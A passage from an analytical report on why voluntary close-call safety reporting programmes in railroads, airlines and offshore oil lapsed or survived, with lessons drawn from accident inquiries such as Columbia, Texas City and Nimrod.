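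Managers and union representatives at Site 1 both worried about confidentiality under the new plan. The railroad feared that the public would be able to recognise it in the database even without its name, a reasonable fear when so few railroads took part. The FRA did not extend the site's waiver. The parties then failed to reach a new programme agreement, and Site 1 left a few years after the pilot. When its managers later considered coming back, they also had doubts about the protection for workers who report events that the railroad already knows about.

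This is more likely to have happened because the terms had become worse than because of a capability trap. Under the new arrangement, the railroad would bear the risk of embarrassment or a lawsuit, while other railroads would receive much of the benefit from its reports. Nobody at Site 1 seems to have decided that the programme had run out of things to fix, or that the review team's hours would be better spent moving trains. The first local sponsor was very enthusiastic and his successors were less so, but the evaluators still rated their support as good.

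Interviewees said that Site 1 later set up an internal programme to look for the causes of incidents, but without waivers, so engineers could again lose their certificates over certain errors. The evaluators did not assess this programme. An assessment might have shown how long the gains last after the original protections end.

### Why Site 4 left

Site 4 received plenty of reports, but many lacked detail. Some workers treated the programme mainly as a way out of trouble and said little about what had happened.

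Managers there disputed whether some events qualified for protection, and in a few cases they disciplined the reporter. This seems to have reduced trust, and workers then wrote even less. The review team could not find causes in reports with so little detail, so it had few effective changes to propose. The team's union members did not help carry out the changes that managers accepted. Some of the changes were minor, such as a poster reminding crews to take old paperwork out of the cab and a flyer on how to work remote-control switches.

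Site 4 had no system-wide champion, a senior manager with enough authority to protect the programme across the whole railroad and get corrective actions carried out. The group of managers first assigned to approve changes did not do so, and most of the work fell to local managers. Managers also thought the FRA favoured the unions in disputes over discipline.

In the last year of the pilot, the parties tried to repair the agreement. One proposal would have protected a crew only if every member reported, which would have given the review team several accounts of the same event. National union officials had concerns about making reporting compulsory. The parties found no compromise, and labour and management at the site agreed that it was not worth carrying on as before. The site left at the end of its five years.

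The problems at Site 4 were self-reinforcing, much as in the capability trap, but the site was losing trust rather than working time. It also had no early gains to lose, so it shows how a reporting programme can fail from the start but is less relevant to why managers abandon one that works.

### How Sites 2 and 3 stayed

Both surviving programmes had problems. After the pilot at Site 2, the parties argued over whether managers could discipline a worker who had reported several close calls in one day, and one union considered pulling out. Site 3's review team wanted more detail than reporters gave, and its union members struggled to promote the programme across the whole territory.

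Unlike the other two sites, both sites revised their agreements with the unions and the FRA and accepted NASA as the third party. Site 3 also extended the programme to more workers. Managers at both sites resolved disputes in ways that preserved confidentiality and trust. Ranney and colleagues concluded that running the programme well inside the railroad was necessary for its survival but not sufficient, because outsiders also had to agree to the terms. Site 1 could therefore have lost its programme even if it had been managed well.

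### What four volunteers cannot prove

The two railroads that stayed in the programme carry passengers, and the two that left carry freight. Passenger railroads had an extra reason to stay, because several fatal accidents had put them under pressure to take visible steps on safety. Better management may explain why Sites 2 and 3 stayed and the others left, but so may the type of business, and four railroads are too few to tell which.

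The evaluators' ratings cannot settle the matter either. The evaluators divided their eight broad factors into 35 detailed ones, partly by comparing the sites that had succeeded with those that had not. Factors chosen because they differed between the two groups will naturally differ again when rated. One of the 35, how well the parties renegotiated the agreement, is almost the same as whether the site stayed in the programme.

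Chance would also produce some matches. If a coin toss decided whether each factor was good or bad at each site, a given factor would have a 1 in 16 chance of being good at both sites that stayed and bad at both that left. With 35 independent factors, the chance of at least one such match is about 90 percent. The real factors are not independent coin tosses, but the example shows that four cases can do little to identify the important factor in a long list.

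The way railroads were selected also limits what can be concluded from the results. The recruiters looked for railroads with a strong interest in the programme and enough trust between unions and managers to begin negotiations. Results from such railroads are weak evidence of what would happen at a company where the two sides barely speak, which may be where close calls are hardest to discover. If a railroad joined because it had just had a bad run of accidents, regression to the mean would also have made the programme look more effective than it was.

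Because of the five-year commitment, a manager who lost interest in the second year could cancel meetings or ignore proposals but could not easily end the programme. The pilots therefore cannot show how many reporting programmes would end in their first few years if managers were free to drop them.

Site 1 is one case, but it shows that a programme can end despite good results and even when managers want to continue it. Estimating how often this happens would require a much larger sample.

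### The same weaknesses in a larger programme

By the end of the first evaluation, C3RS had grown to eight railroads, including the two surviving pilots. The number of participating unions had risen from two to 15, as mechanics and track workers joined train crews in the programme. After the programme grew further, the FRA ordered another evaluation. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024) used focus groups, workshops and web surveys between September 2022 and June 2024 to find out how it was working, and reported the results in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*.

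The evaluators found that the remaining barriers to sustaining the programme were largely within the railroads. Managers did not take enough ownership of it or answer for its results. Money and staff were short, and people who understood the programme kept leaving, often without a plan to replace them. Some reports lacked detail, and NASA took a long time to process them. Railroads struggled to carry out corrective actions and document them. One railroad left the programme after its senior managers changed.

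That departure is closer than Site 1's to the loss of support that the models describe, because the managers changed while the terms of the agreement did not. It also fits the pilots, where successors often cared less about the programme than the original champions did. But one departure after a change of managers does not show that the new managers caused it.

Most of these complaints had also arisen in the pilots, where nearly every site had trouble with thin reports, staff turnover and poor records. Ranney and colleagues had published lessons on all three problems in 2019. The problems persisted, which suggests that railroads needed people with the time and authority to act on advice more than they needed further advice.

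The records that did exist contained more administrative measures than physical ones. Multer and colleagues classed 43.5 percent of corrective actions as administrative or organisational, 27.2 percent as symbolic (a category that would normally include signs and markings), 15.5 percent as engineering changes, and 13.8 percent as measures aimed at behaviour. This mix would be expected if review teams proposed measures that could be approved without a large budget. The percentages do not show how much each measure achieved, and a new procedure that stops trains from entering the wrong track may improve safety more than repainting many switches.

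Reports to the programme peaked in 2018 and had not returned to that level by May 2024. The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the programme in between, so the shortfall does not necessarily mean that workers or managers had lost faith in it. A lower count also does not necessarily mean less safety, as Site 1 showed.

Multer and colleagues wanted railroad managers to do more, and the FRA's support staff to do less, once a programme is running. They suggested making C3RS part of each railroad's ordinary safety management and looking to an airline programme as a model for improvements. This advice relies more on managers, whose lack of ownership was the main complaint. Relying on the FRA is also risky, because federal support can shrink. Towards the end of the first evaluation, budget constraints led the FRA to cut its funding for the third party and try fewer follow-up calls to reporters. Railroads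 worried that this would make the reports less complete.

### Metro-North's full-time manager

Metro-North, a passenger railroad in the north-eastern United States, dealt with several of these problems by appointing a dedicated programme manager. On most review teams, people with other duties analyse the reports, pursue corrective actions and explain the programme to their colleagues. When the railroad gets busy, they can easily put off the last two tasks. A dedicated manager can keep that work going and preserve knowledge as team members come and go.

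The railroad also built a dashboard of charts that lets staff examine its report data. This should help them spot recurring hazards and keep the programme's results from being overlooked. The railroad's outreach included a handout called "Mythbusting C3RS", which answered misconceptions about the programme. Outreach has to continue throughout the programme because new employees don't know about it.

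Multer and colleagues considered these practices important to the programme's growth and survival at Metro-North. Their evidence is a case study of a railroad they chose for its good practices. A railroad willing to pay for a full-time manager probably already had unusually committed leaders, who may have sustained the programme in other ways too. The post is still a useful sign of commitment, because it costs money every year and an outsider can see whether anyone holds it. But it is also easy to cut, and a railroad that relies on one person for its records, outreach and follow-up can lose all three in one budget round.

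### The railroads that stayed out

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022) that 23 of the nearly 800 railroads in the United States were taking part in the programme in August 2022. The railroads outside it employed about 77 percent of the workers who could have been eligible. None of the Class I freight railroads, the largest carriers, took part.

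GAO interviewed eight participating railroads and 14 non-participants, including all the Class I freight railroads and four former members. Participants said they had gained safety information and a better safety culture. Non-participants said they already had their own similar reporting systems, or doubted the programme's confidentiality. GAO did not choose a representative sample, so the interviews cannot show how common each reason was. But both reasons match what happened at Site 1, which left the programme over confidentiality and then built its own alternative.

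An internal system may be a good substitute, or it may be a way to avoid outside scrutiny. It has no third party unless the company hires one, and the company can change the rules when it likes. But it does not depend on federal funding or on a national agreement, which is where Site 1's programme broke down. Nobody has compared the two kinds of programme over the same years and on similar railroads, so the railroads' preference for their own systems is hard to judge.

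GAO also found that the FRA and NASA shared success stories with participants but not with the rest of the industry. Railroads deciding whether to join therefore had little chance to see what others had gained. The FRA agreed to publish more, and in 2024 it released the first issue of a newsletter about corrective actions. Success stories may well attract new members, but they don't show how many programmes achieved little.

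The smallest railroads may have only a handful of train crews, so removing a name from a report does little to hide who wrote it, and there may be nobody to spare for a review team. The Federal Railroad Administration's *C3RS Demonstration with SLSI* (2024) describes a trial in which the Short Line Safety Institute, a non-profit body, analyses the reports and sends its findings to all the participating railroads in a newsletter. This spares small companies most of the work, but it loses a supposed advantage of the original design, that managers are more likely to fix a problem when their own people have found the cause.

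Belt Railway's *C3RS gaining momentum* describes how the freight railroad introduced C3RS in 2020, stopped, and resumed it in late 2023. About a year later, the railroad's review team assessed its hundredth case. Membership counts taken on a single date miss interruptions like this and probably make participation look steadier than it is.

### The freight railroads' pledge

In March 2023 all the Class I freight railroads committed to joining C3RS as part of a wider government effort on rail safety. If they had all brought in their whole workforces, the programme would have covered most of the industry's workers, but actual participation was slower and much smaller. The Federal Railroad Administration's evaluation of July 2026 covers one unnamed Class I railroad, which was trying the programme with engineers and conductors at three terminals. The trial was due to last 12 months, but the railroad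 extended it to about 18 so that it would end at the same time as a pilot for a third group of workers.

The rail union SMART-TD says it helped set up a pilot on three Norfolk Southern properties. This may be the same pilot, but the matching number of locations alone does not prove it.

The railroad's safety department took an active part in the programme, which Multer and colleagues had found lacking elsewhere. Its staff scheduled meetings and worked with other departments on corrective actions, which left train crews on the review teams less to do outside meetings. Each terminal had its own review team of four union representatives, a manager, an FRA inspector and someone from the safety department. Members knew their terminal well and could often work out what had gone wrong even from a report with little detail.

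The same arrangement kept lessons from spreading. One team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and corrected it at its own terminal. When the evaluators asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but it had not proposed a wider change. People involved in the pilot also thought that separate teams for every terminal would take too many staff if the railroad expanded the programme, so a larger programme may have to do without part of what made the pilot work.

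Workers were wary of the pilot, partly because the railroad had started other safety initiatives and ended them after a year, and a 12-month trial looked like another of these. When a company drops one programme, its workers have reason to doubt the next and may report less, which gives managers a reason to drop that one too. The models in the previous section leave out this effect. The evaluators could not establish how much the railroad's history mattered, because they collected their evidence during the first nine months, when workers would have doubted any new programme.

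Many workers also knew little about the pilot. The railroad introduced it over two days, in conversations with crews between jobs, so workers who were away or hired later missed these conversations. The review teams later set aside time to talk to workers, and one team sought out experienced employees whom others trusted.

Twelve months is also too short for a trial of this kind. At Site 3 in the original pilots, reporting stayed low for 1.1 years before it rose by 39 percent. Reporting held up for 1.4 years at Site 2 and 1.75 years at Site 1 before it fell. A railroad that judged any of these pilots after a year would have missed these changes and had little time to learn whether derailments were falling.

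According to the evaluation, the programme was still a pilot at three terminals more than three years after the pledge, and the railroad had not decided what would follow. The evaluators suggested that the FRA continue the study to record what the railroad decides when the pilot ends.

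## Voluntary programmes in other industries that lapsed, shrank or lasted

Site 1 left the railroad programme because the parties could not settle a new agreement. US airlines faced the same risk every two years, when the airline, the union and the FAA all had to consent to renewing the reporting agreement. In late 2008, three airlines and their pilots' unions failed to agree on renewal. The US offshore oil and gas industry's reporting programme has run since 2015 without such a public breakdown, but it has changed so much that its survival is less meaningful than it seems.

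### How an airline handles a report

In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), airline employees report safety problems, including their own breaches of the rules, and a committee decides how to respond. American Airlines started the first one in 1994. By January 2009, 73 airlines had 172 ASAP agreements, 66 of them with pilots, according to *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General.

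Suppose a pilot climbs 500 feet above the altitude air traffic control assigned. She has 24 hours to file a report with a manager at her own airline. Under the older Aviation Safety Reporting System, the report would go to NASA. The manager passes it to an event review committee with members from the airline, the union and the FAA, who must agree on whether to accept it and what corrective action to recommend. If they cannot agree about an apparent violation, or about a pilot's medical fitness or qualifications, the FAA's member decides. The committee rejects reports that involve suspected crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsehood, and those that show "intentional disregard for safety", which the FAA illustrated with two examples but did not define.

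The airline may not use the pilot's report to discipline her. If the report is the only evidence, the FAA takes no action. If there is other evidence, the FAA sends a warning notice or a letter of correction, and the airline may require extra training. Airlines and pilots disagreed about whether the airline could discipline her using evidence it had found itself.

### Four lapses over discipline

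Delta's pilots were the first to leave, in December 2006. Their union objected to the airline giving extra check rides (tests of flying skill) to pilots who filed reports. According to Delta's managers, the union thought the airline should not even interview a pilot who had filed a report.

The agreement at American was due to end in the spring of 2008, but the FAA extended it at the union's request while talks continued, according to ISHN's *Pilots, airline extend safety program*. The union wanted stronger protection for reporters and, NBC DFW reported, accused American of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses. The two sides could not agree on wording to limit the airline's power to punish when it had learned of an event independently of the pilot's report. The programme ended in October 2008, after 14 years and during contract negotiations, according to the Flight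 Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines' Safety Program Demise* (2008). An editorial in AeroSafety World (2008) gave its writer's first reaction as "they invented ASAP." The pilots' programmes at Comair and US Airways lapsed at about the same time over similar disagreements.

Money and staff time do not appear as causes in any of the published accounts, and every party said it wanted the programme back. The lapses therefore look more like the failed renegotiation at Site 1 and the discipline disputes at Site 4 than like a capability trap. But airlines and unions may have been arguing about more than safety. When an agreement expires during a pay dispute, each side can gain by refusing to agree, and the FAA's acting head urged them to "separate safety from labor issues".

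Three of the four airlines soon moved to restore their programmes. Delta had merged in October 2008 with Northwest, which had a working pilots' programme, and in January 2009 it announced a revised agreement resembling Northwest's. The Inspector General partly credited the FAA, which had pressed for it. By May, US Airways had a new agreement and American was working on one. At Comair the trouble spread to other staff. AIN's *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program* (2010) reported that in August 2010 the machinists' union withdrew the mechanics from their own programme, which they had joined in 2008, and told the airline and the FAA that it no longer trusted anyone to run the programme by the rules.

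The lapses were public, which probably helped. The FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, both called for a settlement. Neither would have had an obvious occasion to do so if pilots had just stopped filing reports.

### Should the agreements expire?

In AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009), William Voss, the president of the Flight Safety Foundation, blamed the programme's problems on the requirement to renew it every two years. He argued that the FAA had designed the programme as an experiment and that, 14 years later, any disagreement could still end it. American Airlines' manager of flight safety thought the problems would probably not have come up without the renewal rule. Rory Kay, safety chairman of the largest pilots' union, disagreed. He said the programmes depend on trust between particular people, which has to be rebuilt when those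 people change.

Four of about 70 pilots' agreements lapsed in a little over two years. Each agreement should have come up for renewal about once in that time, so the failure rate was roughly 6 percent per renewal. If every renewal carried the same risk, about a third of programmes would lapse at least once in 14 years, or seven renewals. This estimate is rough because it rests on only four lapses, and the count includes only those that made news.

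Kay's argument seems stronger on one point. Without an expiry date, American's pilots would still have believed that the airline was punishing people who reported, and they could have protected themselves by not reporting, which would have left the agreement in force but with few reports. But a renewal every two years is a poor way to rebuild trust if it falls during a pay dispute. A fixed review that keeps the old terms in force until the parties agree on new ones would let both sides object without stopping the programme.

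### Too harsh for pilots, too lenient for auditors

Pilots complained of punishment, but the Inspector General's auditors worried that the programme was too lenient. Their audit stemmed from a case in El Paso, Texas, where a contract mechanic died on 16 January 2006 while looking for an oil leak in an engine that two pilots were running. The pilots filed a report within 24 hours, and the committee accepted it. They later received letters of warning. The FAA's member of the committee had once flown for the same airline, and another FAA inspector complained.

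The auditors wanted the FAA to exclude accidents, because investigators examine those anyway and a reporting programme is meant to find problems that would otherwise stay hidden. The FAA declined, arguing that people might be more candid in a report than in an interview with an investigator. The auditors also criticised committees that treated the programme as an amnesty and regarded even retraining as a penalty. Such a programme needs the trust of both workers who fear punishment and outsiders who fear a cover-up, and it can lose the trust of one group by making a concession to the other.

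The audit's findings on results raise more doubt about what managers contribute. In one quarter an airline received 310 reports, and the FAA's file listed three safety improvements. Problems with altitude and checklists appeared quarter after quarter with the same proposed remedies. At one airline, missed checklist items were the most serious events in the first quarter of 2006 and were supposed to be emphasised in retraining, but the problem continued for at least two more quarters. The FAA could have ended a programme that failed to complete its corrective actions, but its inspectors copied the repeated items into their reports and sent them on.

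These figures may make the programmes look less effective than they were. Inspectors were only required to list notable improvements, and confidentiality rules kept the auditors from reading the airlines' own records. Some problems will also recur however good the remedy is, because pilots fly many thousands of approaches. Still, although the airlines in the audit had signed agreements and working committees, nobody at the FAA could say how much they were fixing.

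Court-ordered disclosure was another threat. After a Comair jet crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006, killing 49 people, a federal judge upheld an order to release the airline's ASAP reports, noting that Congress could have protected them by law but never had. The Flight Safety Foundation and others estimated that about 98 percent of voluntarily disclosed information would disappear if it exposed people to prosecution and penalties. That figure was the opinion of people campaigning for legal protection, but the ruling could discourage pilots from reporting even if the estimate was wrong.

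### An offshore programme that stopped relying on workers

Offshore companies gained the legal protection that the airlines lacked. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates offshore safety in the US, was created in the reorganisation that followed the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil disaster. In 2013 it asked the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which also handled reports for the first railroad pilot programmes, to build a programme for reporting close calls. The programme is called SafeOCS, after the Outer Continental Shelf, where the companies drill.

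The original plan was for workers to report individually. When BSEE presented it at public meetings in 2014, companies said they would rather not burden employees and proposed to send in the information themselves after verifying it. *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data* (Collia and Moreau, 2019) describes this exchange from the statistics bureau's side. The reporting line still opened to both individual workers and companies in May 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *BSEE Chief Says Offshore Incidents Declining* (2015). Three years later, only companies were reporting, and only events that regulations required them to report, according to *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data (ISD) Program* (Collia and Pittman, 2018). This was a presentation by the programme's own managers, who had no reason to make it look worse.

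By then they were already replacing it. At a meeting in April 2016, 62 people from 47 companies had discussed a shared database meant to avoid adding another layer of reporting. Six oil and gas operators, two drilling companies and a service company then volunteered to pilot what became the Industry Safety Data programme. They gave the statistics bureau their internal records for 2014 to 2017, and the bureau converted them to a common format. The companies supplied staff for almost two years. The pilot ended in June 2019, six years after BSEE first proposed a programme.

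The confidentiality law made this possible. Courts cannot demand the companies' reports, regulators cannot use them for enforcement, and a federal employee who discloses them can go to prison for up to five years. BSEE pays for the programme but sees only the published totals. The nine companies said that this law and their signed agreements settled their legal worries. Site 1 would have lost the same law's protection by moving to NASA.

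But the programme no longer does quite what BSEE first intended. Workers still tell their employers about many close calls, and those can reach the database, but events they hide from their employers cannot. If offshore workers keep as much from their employers as workers did at three of the railroad pilots, company records would miss more than half of what a protected channel for workers could collect. However, company records arrive in bulk, and someone has usually checked them.

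Participation is hard to follow because the figures use different measures. In July 2018 BSEE's director said he had raised participation from the 3 percent he inherited to 59 percent. BSEE (2018) did not specify what the 3 percent was a share of, and its announcement accompanied a report on equipment failures that companies were legally required to disclose. In 2023 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported that companies with more than 90 percent of offshore production took part in the voluntary programme. Production is a generous measure because it counts the operators who own the oil. *More than a decade after Deepwater Horizon, report looks at offshore oil safety*, Safety+Health's account of the same study, noted that contractors do 80 percent or more of the work and that not all contractors or operators take part.

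The voluntary programme has survived one lapse in its approval to collect data, which US agencies need from the White House budget office. OMB.report's *Industry Safety Data Program* lists an approval in August 2018, a form that expired in November 2021 and a reinstatement in March 2023. Staff presented the programme at an industry conference in May 2022, so nobody seems to have abandoned it during the gap, though companies may have sent less data.

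SafeOCS faces a larger test in the proposed changes to its sponsor, BSEE. The Congressional Research Service's *Offshore Energy Agency Appropriations, FY2026* reports that the administration asked Congress to cut BSEE's budget for the 2026 financial year by 35 percent, from $220.4 million to $143.4 million, while a House bill set it at $211.9 million. In April 2026 the Department of the Interior (2026) proposed merging BSEE with the bureau that manages offshore energy resources, which would reverse part of the separation made after Deepwater Horizon. SafeOCS was still running in May 2026, and its website describes the voluntary programme as ongoing. However, the last item about that programme in SafeOCS's *Latest Updates* (2026) is from July 2024, and the later news is mostly about equipment reports, which companies must file.

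### What a legal duty secured

The statistics bureau also receives compulsory reports of equipment failures, which can be compared with the voluntary reports. Since 2016 offshore operators have had to report failures of well control equipment, mainly the blowout preventer, a stack of valves that can seal a well if oil or gas surges up it. The same confidentiality law covers both kinds of report.

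In 2017, the first full year, 18 of 25 operators reported failures. The other seven drilled only about 10 percent of the new wells, so they may have had no failures to report. But four operators supplied 81.8 percent of the reported failures while drilling 32.7 percent of the new wells, which is about nine times as many failures per new well as the other operators combined. Equipment could explain some of that difference, since preventers on the seabed are more complex and accounted for most of the reports, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it. Reported failures, adjusted for rig activity, fell by half from 2016 to 2017. As with the railroads' close calls, it is impossible to tell from the count alone whether equipment improved or operators reported less.

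Companies were better at reporting failures than at following them up. When a failure forces a crew to pull the preventer up, the regulator expects a root cause analysis. In 2017, such failures involved 18 components, and companies sent only 12 of them ashore for closer examination.

This is some evidence that compulsory reporting can produce reports without complete analysis. It doesn't show that the analysis got worse over time, because it was already incomplete in the first full year and there are no comparable data for later years. The compulsory programme has since produced work that a programme that only collected reports would not need, including a revised reporting form and a study of safety valve failures from 2017 to 2024.

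Legal duties work best on things that a regulator can count. The companies that file BSEE's compulsory annual performance survey accounted for 84.5 percent of offshore production in 2010, its first compulsory year, and at least 96 percent in every year since, according to BSEE (2025). The offshore rules also require companies to run safety management systems and investigate events that could have been serious. Companies must record the results for the next hazard analysis or audit, but according to the SafeOCS website, they typically do not have to report them to BSEE or share them with anyone. BSEE can require a safety management system only from operators, even though contractors do most of the work.

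US aviation is also relying more on legal requirements. A 2024 federal rule required more companies to have a safety management system, and charter and commuter operators have until May 2027 to comply. The rule will be a useful test of this approach once inspectors can compare what operators recorded with what they fixed. It does not solve the problem that stopped American's programme, because even a law that requires airlines to accept reports cannot make pilots admit mistakes that nobody else saw.

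### Funding, unions and law as explanations

| Programme | Who supplies money and staff | Who can stop it | What tested it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' ASAPs | Airline, union and FAA | Any of the three, at renewal | Discipline of pilots who had reported | Four lapsed; two were back by May 2009 and a third was under negotiation |
| SafeOCS, reports by workers | BSEE | BSEE, or workers by staying silent | Companies preferred to report themselves | Only companies were reporting by 2018 |
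| SafeOCS, voluntary company data | BSEE and the companies | BSEE, or each company for itself | An expired approval, then proposed budget cuts | Officially ongoing in 2026 |
| SafeOCS, compulsory equipment reports | BSEE and the companies | BSEE, by changing its rules | Uneven reporting and follow-up | Active in 2026 |

Outside funding explains little of why some programmes lasted and others did not. It has kept SafeOCS open through years of low participation that a company probably would not have paid for. But the FRA also paid to have railroad reports processed, and two of its four pilot railroads left anyway. The airlines' programmes lapsed with no recorded dispute about cost. Outside funding removes one of management's reasons to withdraw, but it also means that a federal budget decision can end a programme that every company is happy with.

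The effect of union co-ownership is harder to judge. A union with a say over renewal can stop a programme, and the pilots' unions helped stop four, but they were defending the protection from discipline that reporting depends on. Published accounts of the offshore programme's move from workers' reports to companies' reports mention objections from companies but no bargaining with workers. The airline programmes broke down publicly and mostly recovered within about two years, whereas the offshore channel for workers quietly fell out of use. This contrast is only suggestive, because there is just one industry on each side.

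A legal duty to report seems to keep a programme in existence, at least while the regulator wants it. Legal protection for the reports may matter as much. Offshore companies agreed to share their records once they had this protection, Site 1 left after the FRA decided to remove it, and the airlines' advocates were asking Congress for it in 2008. However, it protects the company from lawsuits and publicity, and doesn't protect a worker whose manager wants to punish her.

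Voluntary programmes, like compulsory ones, can follow procedure and achieve little. The airline that received 310 reports and recorded three improvements was running a voluntary programme with a union, a regulator and a signed agreement. In both industries, the weak point came after the report, when somebody had to spend money or time on a remedy and somebody else had to check it.

### Programmes that left no record

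These histories mostly cover large or famous programmes. American's lapse made national news because the airline had started the first ASAP. A small airline that let its mechanics' programme expire would probably have attracted no attention, and the departure of Comair's mechanics is on record because their union announced it. Much of what is known about SafeOCS comes from the agencies that fund and run it.

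This skews the sample towards disputes. When a union walks out, it issues a statement and a regulator responds, but a manager can stop replacing the people who read reports without announcing it. The capability trap predicts this second kind of ending. The lack of clear examples in these histories is therefore weak evidence that such endings are rare. The one trace of them may be the list of airline problems that came back every quarter with the same remedy.

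## What accident investigations found about weakened safety programmes

When a manager quietly stops staffing a safety programme, outsiders can find little sign of it unless a fatal accident allows investigators to obtain internal budgets, minutes and testimony. Official inquiries obtained such evidence after four disasters in organisations that already had safety staff, written procedures and earlier warnings. Only the inquiry into the collision near Washington dealt directly with reports of close calls. The other three examined the people who were supposed to act on such information.

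### NASA's safety staff before Columbia

After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA created a headquarters safety office as a check on the managers who ran the shuttle. Seven more astronauts died on 1 February 2003, when Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank at launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the new office had never become independent, because safety staff across NASA still got their funding from the programmes they checked. Shuttle managers could therefore decide how much checking to pay for.

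Those managers were short of money and time. NASA had been cutting costs for years, and it had committed to launching Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, in February 2004. The board's chairman, Harold Gehman, said some parts of NASA denied there was any schedule pressure while others were "screaming" that there was (*Investigators say NASA culture partly to blame for shuttle explosion*, Government Executive, 2003). Both sides may have been sincere, since people who set a deadline often feel less pressure from it than people who have to meet it.

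Foam had hit shuttles before, and managers had come to see the strikes as abnormal but acceptable. In October 2002 a large piece struck a booster on the shuttle Atlantis. Managers asked for an analysis but let its deadline slip until after Columbia's flight. While Columbia was in orbit, they also missed opportunities to find out how badly a foam strike had damaged it, such as requesting satellite photographs.

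NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of trouble. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, shuttle safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do that analysis.

The board's report is ambiguous about whether NASA's safety work had weakened since the reform or had never been strong. In a passage quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, the board concluded that a "silent safety program" and schedule pressure "had returned" by the eve of the accident. That would mean the reform worked for a time and then lost support, much as in the capability trap. Another passage, quoted in The Vindicator's *NASA culture at fault*, describes flawed practices that "continued for 20 years", which would mean the reform changed little beyond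 NASA's organisation chart. The funding arrangement fits this second reading better, because it left shuttle managers with power over the safety staff from the start.

### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, flammable liquid overfilled a drum that vented straight into the air at BP's refinery in Texas City. The liquid shot out of the drum's stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All the dead were in or near trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the drum.

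BP acquired the Texas City refinery through its merger with Amoco in 1999, after BP managers at Lima had shown what a refinery could gain by spending more on maintenance. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting by Amoco and then BP had left Texas City "vulnerable to a catastrophe". CBS News reported that BP ordered a 25 percent cut in fixed spending soon after the merger. Safety can suffer under such a target even if nobody decides that it matters less, because each site has to find the savings and maintenance is a tempting place to look.

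Workplace injury rates at BP's Texas City refinery had nevertheless fallen by 70 percent, which led the company to believe that conditions were improving, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. The company had also discussed earlier deaths at the site and set up a team to audit compliance with safety rules during maintenance.

Injury rates mostly measure personal safety, such as avoiding slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Process safety means keeping flammable and toxic materials inside the equipment. Managers who are careful about everything can improve both, but the two depend on different work. For example, gloves and handrails reduce injuries but don't make a drum less likely to overflow. Replacing the drum would hardly have changed the injury rate in an ordinary year.

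Explosions are too rare to use as a measure of safety. A refinery with a 1 in 50 chance of a major explosion each year has about an 82 percent chance of going ten years without one. If cuts double the yearly risk, that chance is still about 66 percent. Injuries are frequent enough to show a trend, so managers watch them, but a falling injury rate does not show whether the risk of an explosion has doubled.

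OSHA, the federal workplace regulator, also used injury rates to decide where to send inspectors, concentrating on sites with high rates. A low rate could therefore keep inspectors away as well as reassure the company. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* notes that OSHA made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005.

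The Chemical Safety Board found that BP executives had known about safety problems at Texas City before the explosion. Its chairman, Carolyn Merritt, said that BP's senior executives and directors had either never received the process safety audits or had not acted on them (Claims Journal, 2007). Better reporting would help if directors had never received the audits, but not if they had received them and left the budget unchanged.

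A separate panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, examined all five of BP's US refineries and reported in January 2007. It concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that process safety was acceptable.

### A safety review that assumed the aircraft was safe

A long record without a disaster can mislead people about safety. The Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, had been flying for more than 30 years when one of the fleet, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. Leaking fuel had met a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to look into the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

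Haddon-Cave contrasted the years after 1998 with an earlier period in which senior engineers had put airworthiness first. From 1998 the Ministry of Defence reorganised military logistics, and the new organisation had to cut its costs by 20 percent. According to BBC News, a former senior officer told the review that people had to be on top of airworthiness in the 1990s, but by 2004 they had to be on top of their budgets to get ahead. If he was right, the ministry could weaken airworthiness procedures without abolishing them, because ambitious officers could see that managing budgets would earn promotion.

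Between 2001 and 2005, the ministry and BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, prepared the aircraft's safety case, a document meant to show from evidence that an aircraft is safe to fly. This work should have found the danger of fuel leaking near the hot pipe. Haddon-Cave concluded that it failed partly because most of those involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe, and treated the work as paperwork. The Independent quotes his finding that BAE "deliberately did not disclose to its customer the scale of the hazard". The ministry, as the customer, also bore substantial responsibility because it failed to check the work properly.

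The warnings included a hot-air duct that burst on another Nimrod in November 2004. Engineers dealt with the duct, but the incident did not prompt a wider look at the danger of having hot pipes close to fuel.

Not everyone accepts that the period before 1998 was good. An openly partisan campaigning website argues in *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings* that the failures began in the mid-1980s and that Haddon-Cave disregarded evidence of this. If this is correct, savings that began in 1998 cannot have caused the decline, which would have begun more than a decade earlier.

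### Close calls near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an army helicopter collided with a regional jet landing at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) describes it as the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001. The hazard was unusually well documented, because pilots, controllers and computers had been recording encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport for years.

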